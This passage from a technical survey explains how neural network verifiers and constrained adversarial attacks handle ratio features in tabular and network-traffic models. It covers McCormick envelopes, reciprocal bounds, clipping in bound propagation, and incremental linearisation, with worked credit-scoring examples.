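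The effect also varies by dataset. All five malware classifiers with ordinary training kept between 93% and 97% accuracy under the constrained attack. The seven constraints in that dataset involve most of its 24,222 features, which makes valid changes hard to find. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust, but surviving an attack does not prove that a model is robust.

### What an attack needs in order to respect a relation

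The constrained attack in these experiments, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, combines two searches. The first follows the model's gradient towards a misclassification and adds a penalty for each broken rule. For a rule a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), which is zero when the rule holds. If this search fails, a slower genetic algorithm tries to cause a misclassification while keeping the change to the input small and satisfying the rules. The attack's rule language includes division, so users can enter ratios directly, unlike in the verifiers' query language.

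A penalty works poorly for an equation such as R = D/I because almost every point in the box violates the equation. The gradient search therefore recomputes R from D and I after each step. Simonetto and colleagues tested the search without this repair and found that removing it mattered only on the credit data, the one dataset of the four with nonlinear relations. On that dataset, the search reduced TabNet's accuracy to 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it.

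The 2023 version of the study gives a more direct measure. Five of the nine credit rules that Simonetto and colleagues checked are equations. The gradient searches, which used the repair, satisfied all five in every record they produced. The genetic search satisfied one of them in 32% of its records and another in 8%. A verifier cannot use the repair as easily, because recomputing a ratio is simple for one record, but a verifier must cover all records at once and needs a description of the whole curved surface.

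The results also show that a model can withstand one attack and still be far from robust. An older gradient attack by some of the same researchers also took the rules into account, but it left TabTransformer's accuracy on the credit data unchanged at 69.5%. The new gradient search lowered the same model's accuracy to 27.1%, and the full combination lowered it to 7.9%. On the botnet data, a network called RLN still had 94.0% accuracy after 100 rounds of genetic search, but its accuracy fell below 40% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. TabTransformer withstood even 1,000 rounds, but it is not known whether a longer search would succeed.

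Attacks and proofs can still be combined, because they bound the true robustness from opposite sides. If the verifier's input set contains every valid change open to the attacker, then

share proved robust over the box ≤ share truly robust on valid inputs ≤ share that survives a constrained attack

For TabTransformer on the credit data, the right-hand side is 7.9%, so no verifier could prove much more than that under the same limits. For the botnet data it is 95.3%, and the attack gives no lower bound. A verifier that ignores the relations might prove very little here even if the model is robust, which would leave a wide gap between the two bounds.

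### Can the relations be learned from data?

Writing down every relation requires domain knowledge, which CaFA tries to avoid by mining rules from the training records. Each rule forbids a combination of comparisons between two records. The attack changes a record to fool the model, then uses a logic solver to find a nearby record that satisfies the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on phishing, bank-marketing and income data, with two kinds of neural network.

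On the bank data, the researchers selected 5,000 mined rules. Of the genuine test records, 88.3% satisfied every rule, while 75.1% of the deliberately corrupted records broke at least one. An attack's success rate depends heavily on which relations the researchers include. With a small, weak set of rules, about 78% of attempts produced a record that fooled the model and satisfied the rules, but with a stronger set only about 30% did.

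For speed, the method's rules compare a feature only with the same feature in another record, so no single rule can state that one feature equals another divided by a third. The researchers also modified 11 real phishing pages by hand, following the attack's instructions. Up to about 55% of the pages evaded the detector, but using the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible. The rules had missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of links. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest adding features computed by complicated arithmetic as a defence, because such rules cannot represent them.

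Mined rules are also risky as input constraints for a verifier. More than a tenth of the genuine bank records broke at least one rule, so a proof that assumed the rules would not cover those customers. Omitting a relation is safer, because it can only make a proof harder to find. An exact definition such as R = D/I excludes no real inputs, provided the verifier uses the same formula, rounding and default values as the code that computes the feature.

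Most attack research has not tried to enforce such relations. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists eight earlier attacks or groups of attacks on tabular models that ignore them, and only one previous study, by some of the same researchers, that supports them. CaFA counts five of eight earlier papers as handling relations at least partly, in part because it includes statistical correlations and relations learned by a neural network. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 attack studies and treats dependencies between features as a separate requirement from limits on single features. Its examples are a total debt that equals the sum of two debts and a loan capped at a percentage of income. Both are linear if the percentage is fixed, so even an attack that handles them may not handle a ratio feature.

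### What verification work has covered

Aurora is one of the few systems with ratio inputs that researchers have verified as well as attacked. A 2021 tool called whiRL, built on the verifier Marabou, checks how Aurora responds to different network conditions. Its queries describe those conditions by giving each statistic its own range. For example, good conditions mean latency gradients near zero, latency ratios close to 1 and sending ratios of 1 throughout the history.

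These ranges are linear constraints, and for any one statistic they lose nothing, because Aurora never receives the latencies or packet counts behind the ratios. What they leave out is the connection between the statistics. Let M be the lowest mean latency so far, and suppose the latency ratio goes from r₁ to r₂ between two intervals while M stays the same. The mean latency has then changed by M·(r₂ − r₁). It should also have changed by roughly the latency gradient g times the elapsed time T, which gives

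M·(r₂ − r₁) ≈ g·T

A box does not encode this relation. If its ranges are wide enough, it allows the latency gradient to be positive in all ten intervals while the latency ratio falls steadily, which a real connection could hardly produce. It also allows a sending ratio of 0.5 in every interval, where twice as many packets are acknowledged as sent. A real connection can sustain that only briefly, until the backlog of earlier packets has been acknowledged.

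When network conditions are good, the ranges are narrow and the missing relation probably matters little. Latency ratios vary more in congested networks, so a reported failure there is more likely to be impossible in practice. Adding the relation exactly would be difficult, because M and T are not inputs to the neural network and each multiplies another unknown.

Little published work, even from 2025 and 2026, proves properties of tabular or network-traffic models while enforcing nonlinear relations between features. Network size need not be the obstacle. For the credit data, Simonetto and colleagues describe a network with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, a total of 112, which is fewer than in the aircraft networks that verifiers already handle. TabNet and TabTransformer would be harder to verify because they also contain attention layers, which multiply values computed from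 the input.

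## How does a linear over-approximation of a ratio work, and how tight is it?

No set of linear inequalities describes D = I·R exactly, so a verifier that accepts only linear constraints usually needs a linear over-approximation. This is a polytope that contains the whole curved surface and as little else as possible. For a product of two bounded variables, four inequalities define the smallest such polytope, and the variables' bounds determine the coefficients.

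### Four inequalities from four products

Let x lie between a and b, and y between c and d. Then x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are all nonnegative, and so is the product of any two of them. Expanding (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives x·y − c·x − a·y + a·c ≥ 0. If we write w for x·y, this becomes w ≥ a·y + c·x − a·c, which is linear in x, y and w. The other three pairings of an x factor with a y factor each give another inequality. The last column of the table shows these inequalities for the credit example, with income I in [2, 4], debt-to-income ratio R in [1, 2] and debt D = I·R.

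| Product that is never negative | Inequality for w = x·y | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| (x − a)(y − c) | w ≥ a·y + c·x − a·c | D ≥ 2R + I − 2 |
| (b − x)(d − y) | w ≥ b·y + d·x − b·d | D ≥ 4R + 2I − 8 |
| (b − x)(y − c) | w ≤ b·y + c·x − b·c | D ≤ 4R + I − 4 |
| (x − a)(d − y) | w ≤ a·y + d·x − a·d | D ≤ 2R + 2I − 4 |

These four inequalities form the McCormick envelope. In *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*, McCormick (1976) showed how to bound a nonconvex problem from below by convex ones, and used the bounds to discard regions that could not contain the minimum. Branch-and-bound verifiers discard branches in much the same way.

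The linear over-approximation also works with standardised features, because inequalities derived in the original units stay linear when rewritten in terms of those features.

### How large the error can get

The distance between the surface and each plane equals the product used to derive that plane. For example, w exceeds the first lower bound by (x − a)(y − c). Only the higher of the two lower planes matters at any point, so the error on the lower side is the smaller of (x − a)(y − c) and (b − x)(d − y).

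The smaller of two non-negative numbers is at most the square root of their product, which here is the square root of (x − a)(b − x) · (y − c)(d − y). The first pair of factors is at most (b − a)²/4 and the second at most (d − c)²/4, both at the midpoints. The largest error is therefore

(b − a)(d − c)/4

and it occurs at the centre of the box. The upper side works the same way. Beach, Burlacu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming*, use this formula to compare ways of dividing up a product's range. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) derives it differently, by looking for the worst point along the line where two of the planes meet.

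In the credit example, the largest error is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. At an income of 3 and a ratio of 1.5, the true debt is 4.5. The envelope allows any debt from 4 to 5 there, while the box allows any from 2 to 8. The envelope's volume is (b − a)²(d − c)²/6, which is 2/3 here. The box has a volume of 12, so the four inequalities remove about 94% of it.

The error depends on the widths of the income and ratio ranges, so it helps to find tight limits on both first. Suppose the author knows only that income is between 2 and 4 and debt between 2 and 8. The ratio can then be anything from 0.5 to 4, and the largest error rises to 2 × 3.5/4 = 1.75. If there is a stated limit on the ratio itself, using it may reduce the error more than any later refinement.

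Splitting the box shrinks the error. Halving the income range gives two boxes, each with its own envelope and a largest error of 0.25. Halving the ratio range as well gives four boxes and a largest error of 0.125. If the pieces are equal, the largest error is inversely proportional to the number of boxes, whichever range is cut. Beach and colleagues proved that equal pieces also minimise the total volume of the envelopes. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes that the envelope converges to the exact product as the intervals narrow, and is exact once either interval shrinks to a single value.

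Reducing the error in the credit example to 0.005 would take 100 boxes. Three independent ratios, each split this way, would need a million combinations, so solvers tend to split only where the current answer is too loose. Some encode the choice of box in the problem itself with variables that can only be 0 or 1. *An Adaptive, Multivariate Partitioning Algorithm for Global Optimization of Nonconvex Programs* (2017) uses one such variable for each piece of a range. Beach and colleagues write the position within the range as a binary number, so L variables distinguish 2ᴸ pieces. When a feature appears in several products, they can reuse its binary digits in all of them.

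### Bounds for a reciprocal

If a ratio's numerator is fixed, the ratio is a constant times 1/x, where x is the denominator. Its graph is then a curve in two dimensions, which can be bounded more tightly than the surface for a ratio of two variables.

For positive x the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Every tangent therefore lies below it, and the secant, the straight line joining its two ends, lies above it. If x is between l and u, with l positive, then for any point p in that range

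- 1/x ≥ 2/p − x/p² (the tangent at p)
- 1/x ≤ 1/l + 1/u − x/(l·u) (the secant)

The first bound is off by (x − p)²/(p²·x) and the second by (x − l)(u − x)/(l·u·x). Neither expression can be negative, which proves both bounds. Beach and colleagues bound x² in a similar way, from below by its tangents at the two ends of the interval and from above by the secant. These bounds are the McCormick envelope of a product whose two factors are the same variable.

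Suppose an applicant's debt is fixed at 4 while income varies between 2 and 4, so that R = 4/I. Substituting D = 4 into the four inequalities leaves three distinct lines: the secant R ≤ 3 − I/2 and the tangents at the two ends, R ≥ 4 − I and R ≥ 2 − I/4. The tangents cross at an income of 8/3, where they allow a ratio as low as 1.33 although the true ratio is 1.5. A third tangent at that income removes the lower bound's error there. Adding more tangents can make the lower bound as accurate as needed without splitting the income range, but the upper bound given by the secant improves only when the range is split.

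A secant can be very loose when the denominator's range is wide. Its largest error over a range from l to u is (1/√l − 1/√u)², which is 0.04 for incomes between 2 and 4 but about 994 for a network flow lasting between a millisecond and 100 seconds. At a duration of 0.3 seconds, the true reciprocal is about 3, but the secant allows values up to 997.

For negative x, the secant lies below the curve and the tangents lie above it instead. If the range of x includes zero, the reciprocal is unbounded on either side of zero and has no linear bounds, so the query needs a separate case for each sign.

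### Why a proof survives and a counterexample may not

Like the box, the envelope contains every real applicant, so a proof over it holds for all of them. A "satisfiable" answer is less reliable, because the verifier may have found a point off the surface. If the reported income multiplied by the reported ratio does not equal the reported debt, the counterexample is spurious and the query remains undecided.

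A proof covers everyone only if the polytope contains the whole surface. Limits that are too narrow leave part of the surface out, as they do with a box. Rounding the coefficients can also push a plane slightly through the surface, so a careful implementation rounds them in the direction that moves the plane outwards.

Fitting planes to sampled points carries a larger risk of the same kind, because a plane may cut through the surface between the samples. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that bounds a product-like surface this way, and so must check for such crossings and shift the plane. The four McCormick inequalities need no such check, because algebra guarantees that they hold at every point in the box.

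### When the envelope loses nothing

The envelope gives the exact answer when there is a single product and the requirement is linear. Because D = I·R, any linear function of I, R and D is linear in I when R is fixed, so it is smallest at one end of the income range. With I fixed at that end, the function is linear in R, so it is smallest at one end of the ratio range. The minimum over all real applicants is therefore at one of four corners, (I, R, D) = (2, 1, 2), (2, 2, 4), (4, 1, 4) or (4, 2, 8).

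The envelope is the tetrahedron with these four corners, and a linear function over a tetrahedron also reaches its minimum at a corner. Every linear function therefore has the same minimum over the envelope as over the surface. This makes the envelope the convex hull of the surface, the smallest convex set that contains it.

*Convex Hull Representations for Bounded Products of Variables* (Anstreicher, Burer and Park, 2020) calls this result well known. *Stronger relaxation for MINLP* (Müller, Gleixner and Serrano) credits it to McCormick's paper and a 1983 paper by Al-Khayyal and Falk. *Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming* (Al-Khayyal) describes Al-Khayyal and Falk's branch-and-bound algorithm for finding global solutions to bilinear problems over a box.

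In the bank's problem from the previous section, the envelope gives the exact maximum score. The score was D − 1.5·I, with income in [2, 4] and the ratio in [1, 1.25], and the box allowed an impossible applicant with a score of 2. For these ranges, the last inequality in the table becomes D ≤ 2R + 1.25·I − 2.5. Since R is at most 1.25, this implies D ≤ 1.25·I, which excludes the impossible applicant and lowers the bound on the score to the true maximum of −0.5.

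### Extra limits and several products

The convex-hull result assumes that nothing else restricts the product. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1 and a rule caps their product, w, at 0.4. At x = y = 0.4, the four inequalities and the cap allow w = 0.4, but the convex hull of the valid points allows at most 0.253.

Anstreicher and colleagues showed that one more constraint, w² ≤ 0.4·x·y, completes the description of the hull. This is a second-order cone constraint, which some optimisation solvers handle efficiently, but it is curved, so a verifier restricted to linear constraints can use only tangents to it. A product bounded both below and above needs up to three such constraints, each for a different part of the box. A linear relation between the two factors also changes the hull. Locatelli (2016), in *On the computation of convex envelopes for bivariate functions through KKT conditions*,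 gives a procedure for finding the tightest convex lower bound on a product over any polytope.

An easier remedy is to use the cap to narrow the ranges before building the envelope. In the credit example, if debt cannot exceed 3, then income is at most 3, because the ratio is at least 1, and the ratio is at most 1.5, because income is at least 2. The largest error then drops from 0.5 to 0.125.

Bounding several products separately can also lose precision, even when each envelope is the tightest possible for its own product. One example is x·y + y·z + x·z, with all three variables between 0 and 1. At the centre of the cube, the true value is 0.75, but each envelope allows its product to be zero, so the sum can be zero too. The three products cannot all be that low together there, so the convex hull of the function's graph allows no value below 0.5 at that point.

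*Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) studies how much looser the relaxation of a sum of products can be when each product has its own envelope. The sum can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each variable and a line between two dots if the sum includes their product. If the lines form no closed loop, separate envelopes are as tight as the convex hull of the sum. This is the case for two ratios with the same denominator, such as debt over income and rent over income, because they need only the products I·R₁ and I·R₂.

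With loops, the loss depends on the signs of the coefficients. Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth (2010), in *Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions*, showed that if all the coefficients are positive, the separate envelopes leave a gap less than twice that of the joint hull. Boland and colleagues found that with random signs and a product for every pair of n variables, the ratio between the two gaps is almost certainly at least √n/4 once n is large, and never exceeds 600√n. The lower bound is below 1 for fewer than 16 variables, so it gives no reason to worry about a credit model with three or four ratios.

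Traffic records have an extra constraint that the hull result doesn't cover. A flow's byte count equals its duration times its bytes per second, and also its packet count times its mean packet length, so these two products must be equal. It follows from these relations and the definition of packet rate that bytes per second equal packets per second times mean packet length. This third relation is redundant for real flows, but adding its envelope can still tighten the polytope.

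### A network that defeats the envelope

ReLUs are another source of error, since they make the output nonlinear in the inputs. Consider a network that computes

y = 2|I − 3| + 4|R − 1.5| + |D − 3.5|

with I in [2, 4], R in [1, 2], D in [2, 8] and D = I·R. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), so the network has six. Its output is a weighted distance from a profile with income 3, ratio 1.5 and debt 3.5. No applicant can match that profile, because 3 × 1.5 is 4.5.

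| Input set | Smallest y | Where (I, R, D) | Is y ≥ 0.4? | Is y ≥ 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | (3, 1.5, 3.5) | no | no |
| Envelope | 0.5 | (3, 1.5, 4) | yes | no |
| Real applicants | 1 | (3, 1.5, 4.5) | yes | yes |

Over the box, the three features can match the profile exactly, so y reaches zero. Over the envelope, D ≥ 2R + I − 2, which can be rearranged as

D − 3.5 ≥ 0.5 + (I − 3) + 2(R − 1.5)

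Moving I below 3 or R below 1.5 lowers the right-hand side, but the network's first two terms rise twice as fast. The minimum is therefore 0.5, at the centre.

For real applicants,

D − 3.5 = 1 + 1.5(I − 3) + 3(R − 1.5) + (I − 3)(R − 1.5)

R is always within 0.5 of 1.5, so the first two terms of the network again outweigh any reduction, now including the one from the product at the end. The minimum is 1.

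A verifier can therefore prove y ≥ 0.4 with the envelope, but not with the box. If the property is y ≥ 0.8, the verifier returns the point (3, 1.5, 4), where y is 0.5. This counterexample is spurious, because an applicant with that income and ratio would owe 4.5 rather than 4 and would score 1.

The corner argument no longer applies because the output has a kink at the centre of the box, where the envelope is least accurate. Fixing each ReLU as active or inactive makes the output linear again, but it also adds constraints such as I ≥ 3. These constraints cut through the tetrahedron and create new corners. One of them, (3, 1.5, 4), lies on the tetrahedron but off the surface.

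All of the error in this example comes from the input set. The output is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, so the lower sides of the triangle relaxation, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, are exact when minimising the output. In a typical network, the ReLU relaxation also adds error until the verifier has split enough cases.

### Getting the inequalities into a verifier

A verifier based on linear programming can use the inequalities directly, with each ratio adding four constraints to every linear program it solves. Bound propagation must be adapted, because it optimises its final linear function over a box using a closed-form formula that does not account for extra inequalities.

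A Lagrange multiplier brings it back. In the bank's problem, every point of the envelope satisfies 1.25·I + 2R − 2.5 − D ≥ 0. Adding any non-negative multiple β of the left-hand side to the score can only raise it, so

D − 1.5·I ≤ D − 1.5·I + β(1.25·I + 2R − 2.5 − D)

The right-hand side is a linear function of the features, and the closed formula gives its maximum over the box. With β = 0 the bound is 2, the score of the impossible applicant. As β increases, the bound falls steadily to −0.5 at β = 1 and then rises. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so a solver that stops before finding the best value gives a looser bound but remains sound.

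The same method works on the six-ReLU network. Linear bound propagation replaces each |z| with a line s·z, for any slope s between −1 and 1. Slopes of −1/2 for the first two terms and 1 for the last give y ≥ −(I − 3) − 2(R − 1.5) + (D − 3.5). Combining this with D ≥ 2R + I − 2 cancels every variable and leaves y ≥ 0.5, the best bound the envelope allows.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, made this fast enough to repeat throughout a branch-and-bound search. Their method, now part of α,β-CROWN, has two versions:

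- **Complete clipping** looks for the best multiplier. For a single constraint, the bound as a function of β consists of straight pieces, which meet where some feature's coefficient changes sign. Sorting those points gives the exact optimum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. It tightens the bounds on selected hidden neurons as well as the output, so the constraints take effect inside the network.
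- **Relaxed clipping** uses each constraint to shrink the box, then recomputes the existing linear bounds over the smaller box. For each feature, it works out how far the feature can go when all the others take their most favourable values. This is cheaper but discards the constraint's slope.

Relaxed clipping cannot shrink the original credit box, because the corners of the envelope already reach every limit of the box. It becomes useful after a split. For example, in a branch where debt is at most 3, the inequality D ≥ 2R + I − 2 limits income to at most 3 and the ratio to at most 1.5. Complete clipping can help from the first step, as the bank's problem shows.

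Zhou and colleagues tested the method on problems that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting the input ranges. The table gives the total time for the instances proved and the number of subproblems in the search.

| Benchmark | Method | Time (s) | Subproblems | Instances proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (controller stability) | no clipping | 115 | 142.3 million | 40 |
| | relaxed | 99 | 92.4 million | 40 |
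| | complete | 84 | 5.3 million | 40 |
| acasxu (aircraft advisories) | no clipping | 281 | 7.2 million | 138 |
| | relaxed | 151 | 3.1 million | 139 |
| | complete | 169 | 1.5 million | 139 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | no clipping | 1,581 | 4.4 million | 194 |
| | relaxed | 1,194 | 2.7 million | 194 |
| | complete | 2,846 | 2.1 million | 194 |

Complete clipping always produced the smallest search, with 96% fewer subproblems on the controller benchmark, but each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, this made the whole run 80% slower than with no clipping. Even when limited to ten iterations, a commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds per round, against 0.0028 seconds for complete clipping, with similar accuracy.

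The largest gains were on stability proofs for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours. The input region in these tasks is the part of a box inside a level set of a nonlinear function, so its boundary is curved, like that of a set defined by ratios.

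The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the search splits ReLUs instead of inputs. For example, the number of instances proved rose from 119 to 126 on one benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another.

The constraints in all these experiments came from the solver's own output bounds and splits, not from ratios. Zhou and colleagues write that the method can also take constraints from other sources. The results are good evidence that a bound-propagation solver can use many linear constraints efficiently, but they don't measure how much a ratio's envelope would help.

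Other tools use similar methods. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a tool that attaches linear inequalities to a zonotope, a kind of symmetric polytope that it passes through the network, and tunes the multipliers by gradient ascent. PyRAT starts from a box without inequalities and adds them at later layers, so ratio constraints would have to be added at the start. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares fast and exact bounds for zonotopes with linear constraints on 45 aircraft queries. Both settled every query, but the fast bounds took 1.0 second on average and the exact ones took 823.3 seconds.

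Whichever solver is used, splitting the income range doesn't tighten the four inequalities, because the verifier isn't given the product they approximate and so can't recompute their coefficients. In the six-ReLU example, splitting at an income of 3 and recomputing the envelope for each half would raise the bound from 0.5 to the true minimum of 1. With the original four inequalities, the spurious point (3, 1.5, 4) remains feasible after every split. Verifiers that treat the multiplication as a node inside the network, as in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), can recompute such bounds for each branch.

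## How does incremental linearisation remove spurious counterexamples?

Incremental linearisation tightens the approximation of a product wherever a spurious counterexample turns up, instead of keeping the same four inequalities throughout the search. *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method for SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. These solvers handle linear constraints well, but most exact methods for products can take doubly exponential time. The method therefore uses a linear solver for the search and checks the products only when that solver finds a candidate solution, which may be spurious.

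### The algorithm

Given a formula with products, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace each product x·y with f(x, y), where f is an unknown function. At first the solver knows only that equal inputs to f give equal outputs. A constant times a variable is already linear and stays as it is.
2. Solve the resulting linear problem. If it has no solution, the original formula has none either, and the algorithm stops.
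3. Otherwise, compare f(x, y) with x·y at the candidate. If they differ, search nearby for a point where they agree. If that search succeeds, the formula has a real solution, and the algorithm stops.
4. If the search fails, add lemmas, which are linear facts that hold for multiplication but fail at the candidate. Then return to step 2.

A solution to a verification query is a counterexample to the requirement. The method needs no separate treatment for ratios, because MathSAT, the solver in which Cimatti and colleagues implemented it, rewrites division as multiplication.

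An "unsatisfiable" answer is sound because every lemma is true of multiplication, which is one of the functions that f could be. Any solution of the original formula therefore also solves the linear problem, however many lemmas the algorithm has added.

Ideally, a few lemmas will settle the question long before f resembles multiplication everywhere. For example, x² + y² ≤ 2 has no solution if x and y are both at least 1.1 in absolute value, because the sum of squares is then at least 2.42. Eight tangent lines are enough to prove this. Where x and y are both positive, two of them give x² ≥ 2.6x − 1.69 and y² ≥ 2.4y − 1.44, so x² + y² is at least 1.17 + 1.2 = 2.37.

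### The lemmas for a product

Cimatti and colleagues use five kinds of lemma:

- **Zero:** f(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = 0 or y = 0. It is positive exactly when x and y have the same sign, and negative exactly when they have opposite signs.
- **Sign:** f(x, y) = f(−x, −y), f(x, y) = −f(−x, y) and f(x, y) = −f(x, −y).
- **Commutativity:** f(x, y) = f(y, x).
- **Monotonicity:** if |x₁| ≤ |x₂| and |y₁| ≤ |y₂|, then |f(x₁, y₁)| ≤ |f(x₂, y₂)|. The conclusion is strict if |x₁| < |x₂| and y₂ ≠ 0, or if |y₁| < |y₂| and x₂ ≠ 0.
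- **Tangent**, at any chosen point (a, b):
  - f(a, y) = a·y and f(x, b) = b·x
  - f(x, y) > b·x + a·y − a·b if x − a and y − b have the same sign
  - f(x, y) < b·x + a·y − a·b if x − a and y − b have opposite signs

The right-hand side of the last two inequalities is the tangent plane to the surface at (a, b). To see why they hold, subtract the plane from the product:

x·y − (b·x + a·y − a·b) = (x − a)(y − b)

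The lines x = a and y = b divide the inputs into four quadrants. The surface lies above the plane in two of them, where the plane is a lower bound, and below it in the other two, where the plane is an upper bound. This is because the surface is saddle-shaped, bending upwards along one diagonal and downwards along the other.

The McCormick envelope is a special case whose four inequalities are the tangent lemmas at the corners of the box, with ≥ and ≤ in place of > and <. The whole box lies in a single quadrant relative to each corner, so each tangent plane is a valid bound throughout the box.

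For the credit network, the tangent lemmas remove most of the spurious counterexamples. Income, ratio and debt are all positive, so the box already implies the zero lemmas. The monotonicity lemmas matter when two products share a variable. If the network also takes a rent-to-income ratio, they ensure that an applicant whose debt ratio is no higher than their rent ratio owes no more than they pay in rent. Separate envelopes for the two products don't guarantee this. For example, at an income of 3 and ratios of 1.5 each, they allow a debt of 5 and a rent of 4.

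### Removing the spurious applicant

The six-ReLU network from the previous section computes y = 2|I − 3| + 4|R − 1.5| + |D − 3.5|. The requirement y ≥ 0.8 holds for every real applicant, but the envelope contains the spurious candidate (I, R, D) = (3, 1.5, 4), where y is 0.5.

The tangent lemma at (3, 1.5) uses the plane 1.5·I + 3·R − 4.5. It also requires D = 3·R when income is exactly 3, which excludes the candidate because its debt would have to be 4.5.

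Points very close to the candidate are still feasible. For example, at an income of 3.01 and a ratio of 1.49, the lemma gives only an upper bound, D < 4.485, because income is above 3 and the ratio is below 1.5. The best lower bound still comes from the original envelope, which allows a debt of 3.99. With that debt, y is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.55, well below 0.8. Moving closer to (3, 1.5) brings y arbitrarily close to 0.5, so the lemma removes the candidate but hardly improves the bound.

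Splitting the box at (3, 1.5) and building a new envelope in each quarter gives the missing lower bounds. The table compares these bounds with the tangent lemma, where T stands for the plane 1.5·I + 3·R − 4.5.

| Quarter | Tangent lemma | Lower bound from the new envelope | Resulting bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ≤ 3, R ≤ 1.5 | D ≥ T | D ≥ T | 1 + 0.5(3 − I) + (1.5 − R) |
| I ≥ 3, R ≥ 1.5 | D ≥ T | D ≥ T | 1 + 3.5(I − 3) + 7(R − 1.5) |
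| I ≥ 3, R ≤ 1.5 | D ≤ T | D ≥ I + 3R − 3 | 1 + 3(I − 3) + (1.5 − R) |
| I ≤ 3, R ≥ 1.5 | D ≤ T | D ≥ 1.5I + 2R − 3 | 1 + 0.5(3 − I) + 6(R − 1.5) |

No bracket in the last column is negative within its quarter, so y is at least 1 everywhere. This proves y ≥ 0.8 and gives the exact minimum. Cutting only the income range at 3 would have been enough for this network.

MathSAT gets the missing bounds from extra tangent lemmas, without building new envelopes. Cimatti and colleagues noticed that the algorithm could loop forever by adding lower bounds where it needed upper ones, or the reverse. MathSAT therefore keeps a frontier for each product, consisting of a range for x and a range for y. Whenever either variable is within its range, the product has both an upper and a lower bound. Both ranges start at 0 and expand to include each new tangent point, and MathSAT adds two extra tangent lemmas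 at each step.

For the candidate at (3, 1.5), the extra lemmas are at (3, 0) and (0, 1.5). With positive features, they amount to these facts:

- D is greater than 3·R if I > 3, and less than 3·R if I < 3.
- D is greater than 1.5·I if R > 1.5, and less than 1.5·I if R < 1.5.

The first, for example, holds because anyone earning more than 3 owes more than 3 times their ratio. At an income of 3.01 and a ratio of 1.49, it raises the lower bound on debt from 3.99 to 4.47. These facts and the tangent lemma at (3, 1.5) together also imply y ≥ 1 in every quarter, so this strategy would settle the query after one spurious candidate.

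A verifier that accepts only non-strict inequalities (≤ and ≥) cannot use the tangent lemma in this form. If the four quadrants include their edges, the candidate (3, 1.5, 4) belongs to all of them, and it passes because two of them require only D ≤ 4.5. No finite set of cases built from non-strict linear inequalities can allow every point the lemma allows and still exclude the candidate, because such a set contains its limit points and the lemma allows points arbitrarily close to the candidate. The four quarter envelopes work with non-strict inequalities if the verifier treats them as the four cases of a single "or", because each requires a debt of at least 4.5 at (3, 1.5).

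### Confirming a real counterexample

A linear solver can return any of infinitely many values, so its candidate will almost never satisfy every product exactly. Checking candidates alone would hardly ever show that a requirement is false, so MathSAT also searches along straight lines through the candidate.

For each product, the search fixes either x or y at its value in the candidate. The product is then linear in the other factor, so the linear solver can enforce it exactly. Cimatti and colleagues give the example x·y = 10, with both variables between 2 and 4. Suppose the solver returns x = 2, y = 4 and f(x, y) = 10, where f(x, y) stands for the product, although 2 × 4 is 8. Fixing y = 4 turns the constraint into 4x = 10, so x = 2.5 and y = 4 satisfy the original constraint.

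Suppose the credit network is required to satisfy y ≥ 1.2, which it does not. The solver might again return (3, 1.5, 4). With income fixed at 3, debt must equal 3·R, and the search can find the real applicant (3, 1.5, 4.5), for whom y is 1, below the required 1.2. If the requirement is y ≥ 0.8, the same search finds nothing, because no real counterexample exists.

The search also keeps every constraint in the formula true or false as it was at the candidate. If the formula encodes each ReLU as two cases, this fixes the case of every ReLU, leaving a small linear problem with two choices for each product. If several ratios share a denominator, fixing that denominator makes all their products linear. However, the search can miss a counterexample that lies off these lines or needs different ReLU cases. When that happens, the algorithm adds lemmas and tries again from the next candidate.

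### Why the algorithm may never stop

Cimatti and colleagues give x·x = 2 as an example on which the algorithm runs forever. The only solutions, √2 and −√2, are irrational, but the linear solver returns only rational values. Every candidate is therefore spurious, every search along a line fails, and the algorithm keeps adding lemmas. The credit constraints R = I and D = 2 lead to the same equation. Stopping once the error is tiny would end the run, but a checker that allows no tolerance on inputs would reject the resulting approximate counterexample.

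A true requirement is easier to prove when it holds with some margin. The six-ReLU network's output changes by at most as much as the debt does, and its true minimum is 1, so an envelope with an error below 0.2 is enough to prove y ≥ 0.8. Cutting the income range into three equal slices reduces the error from 0.5 to about 0.17, which is sufficient wherever the spurious candidate was.

Proving y ≥ 1 leaves no margin for error, so whether the proof succeeds depends on where the cuts fall. If (3, 1.5) lies strictly inside a piece, that piece's envelope allows a debt below 4.5 there, so y can fall below 1. Smaller pieces reduce this error but never remove it. A cut through I = 3 or R = 1.5 completes the proof immediately. This makes the candidates a good guide to where to cut, although the solver may not return ones with the right coordinates.

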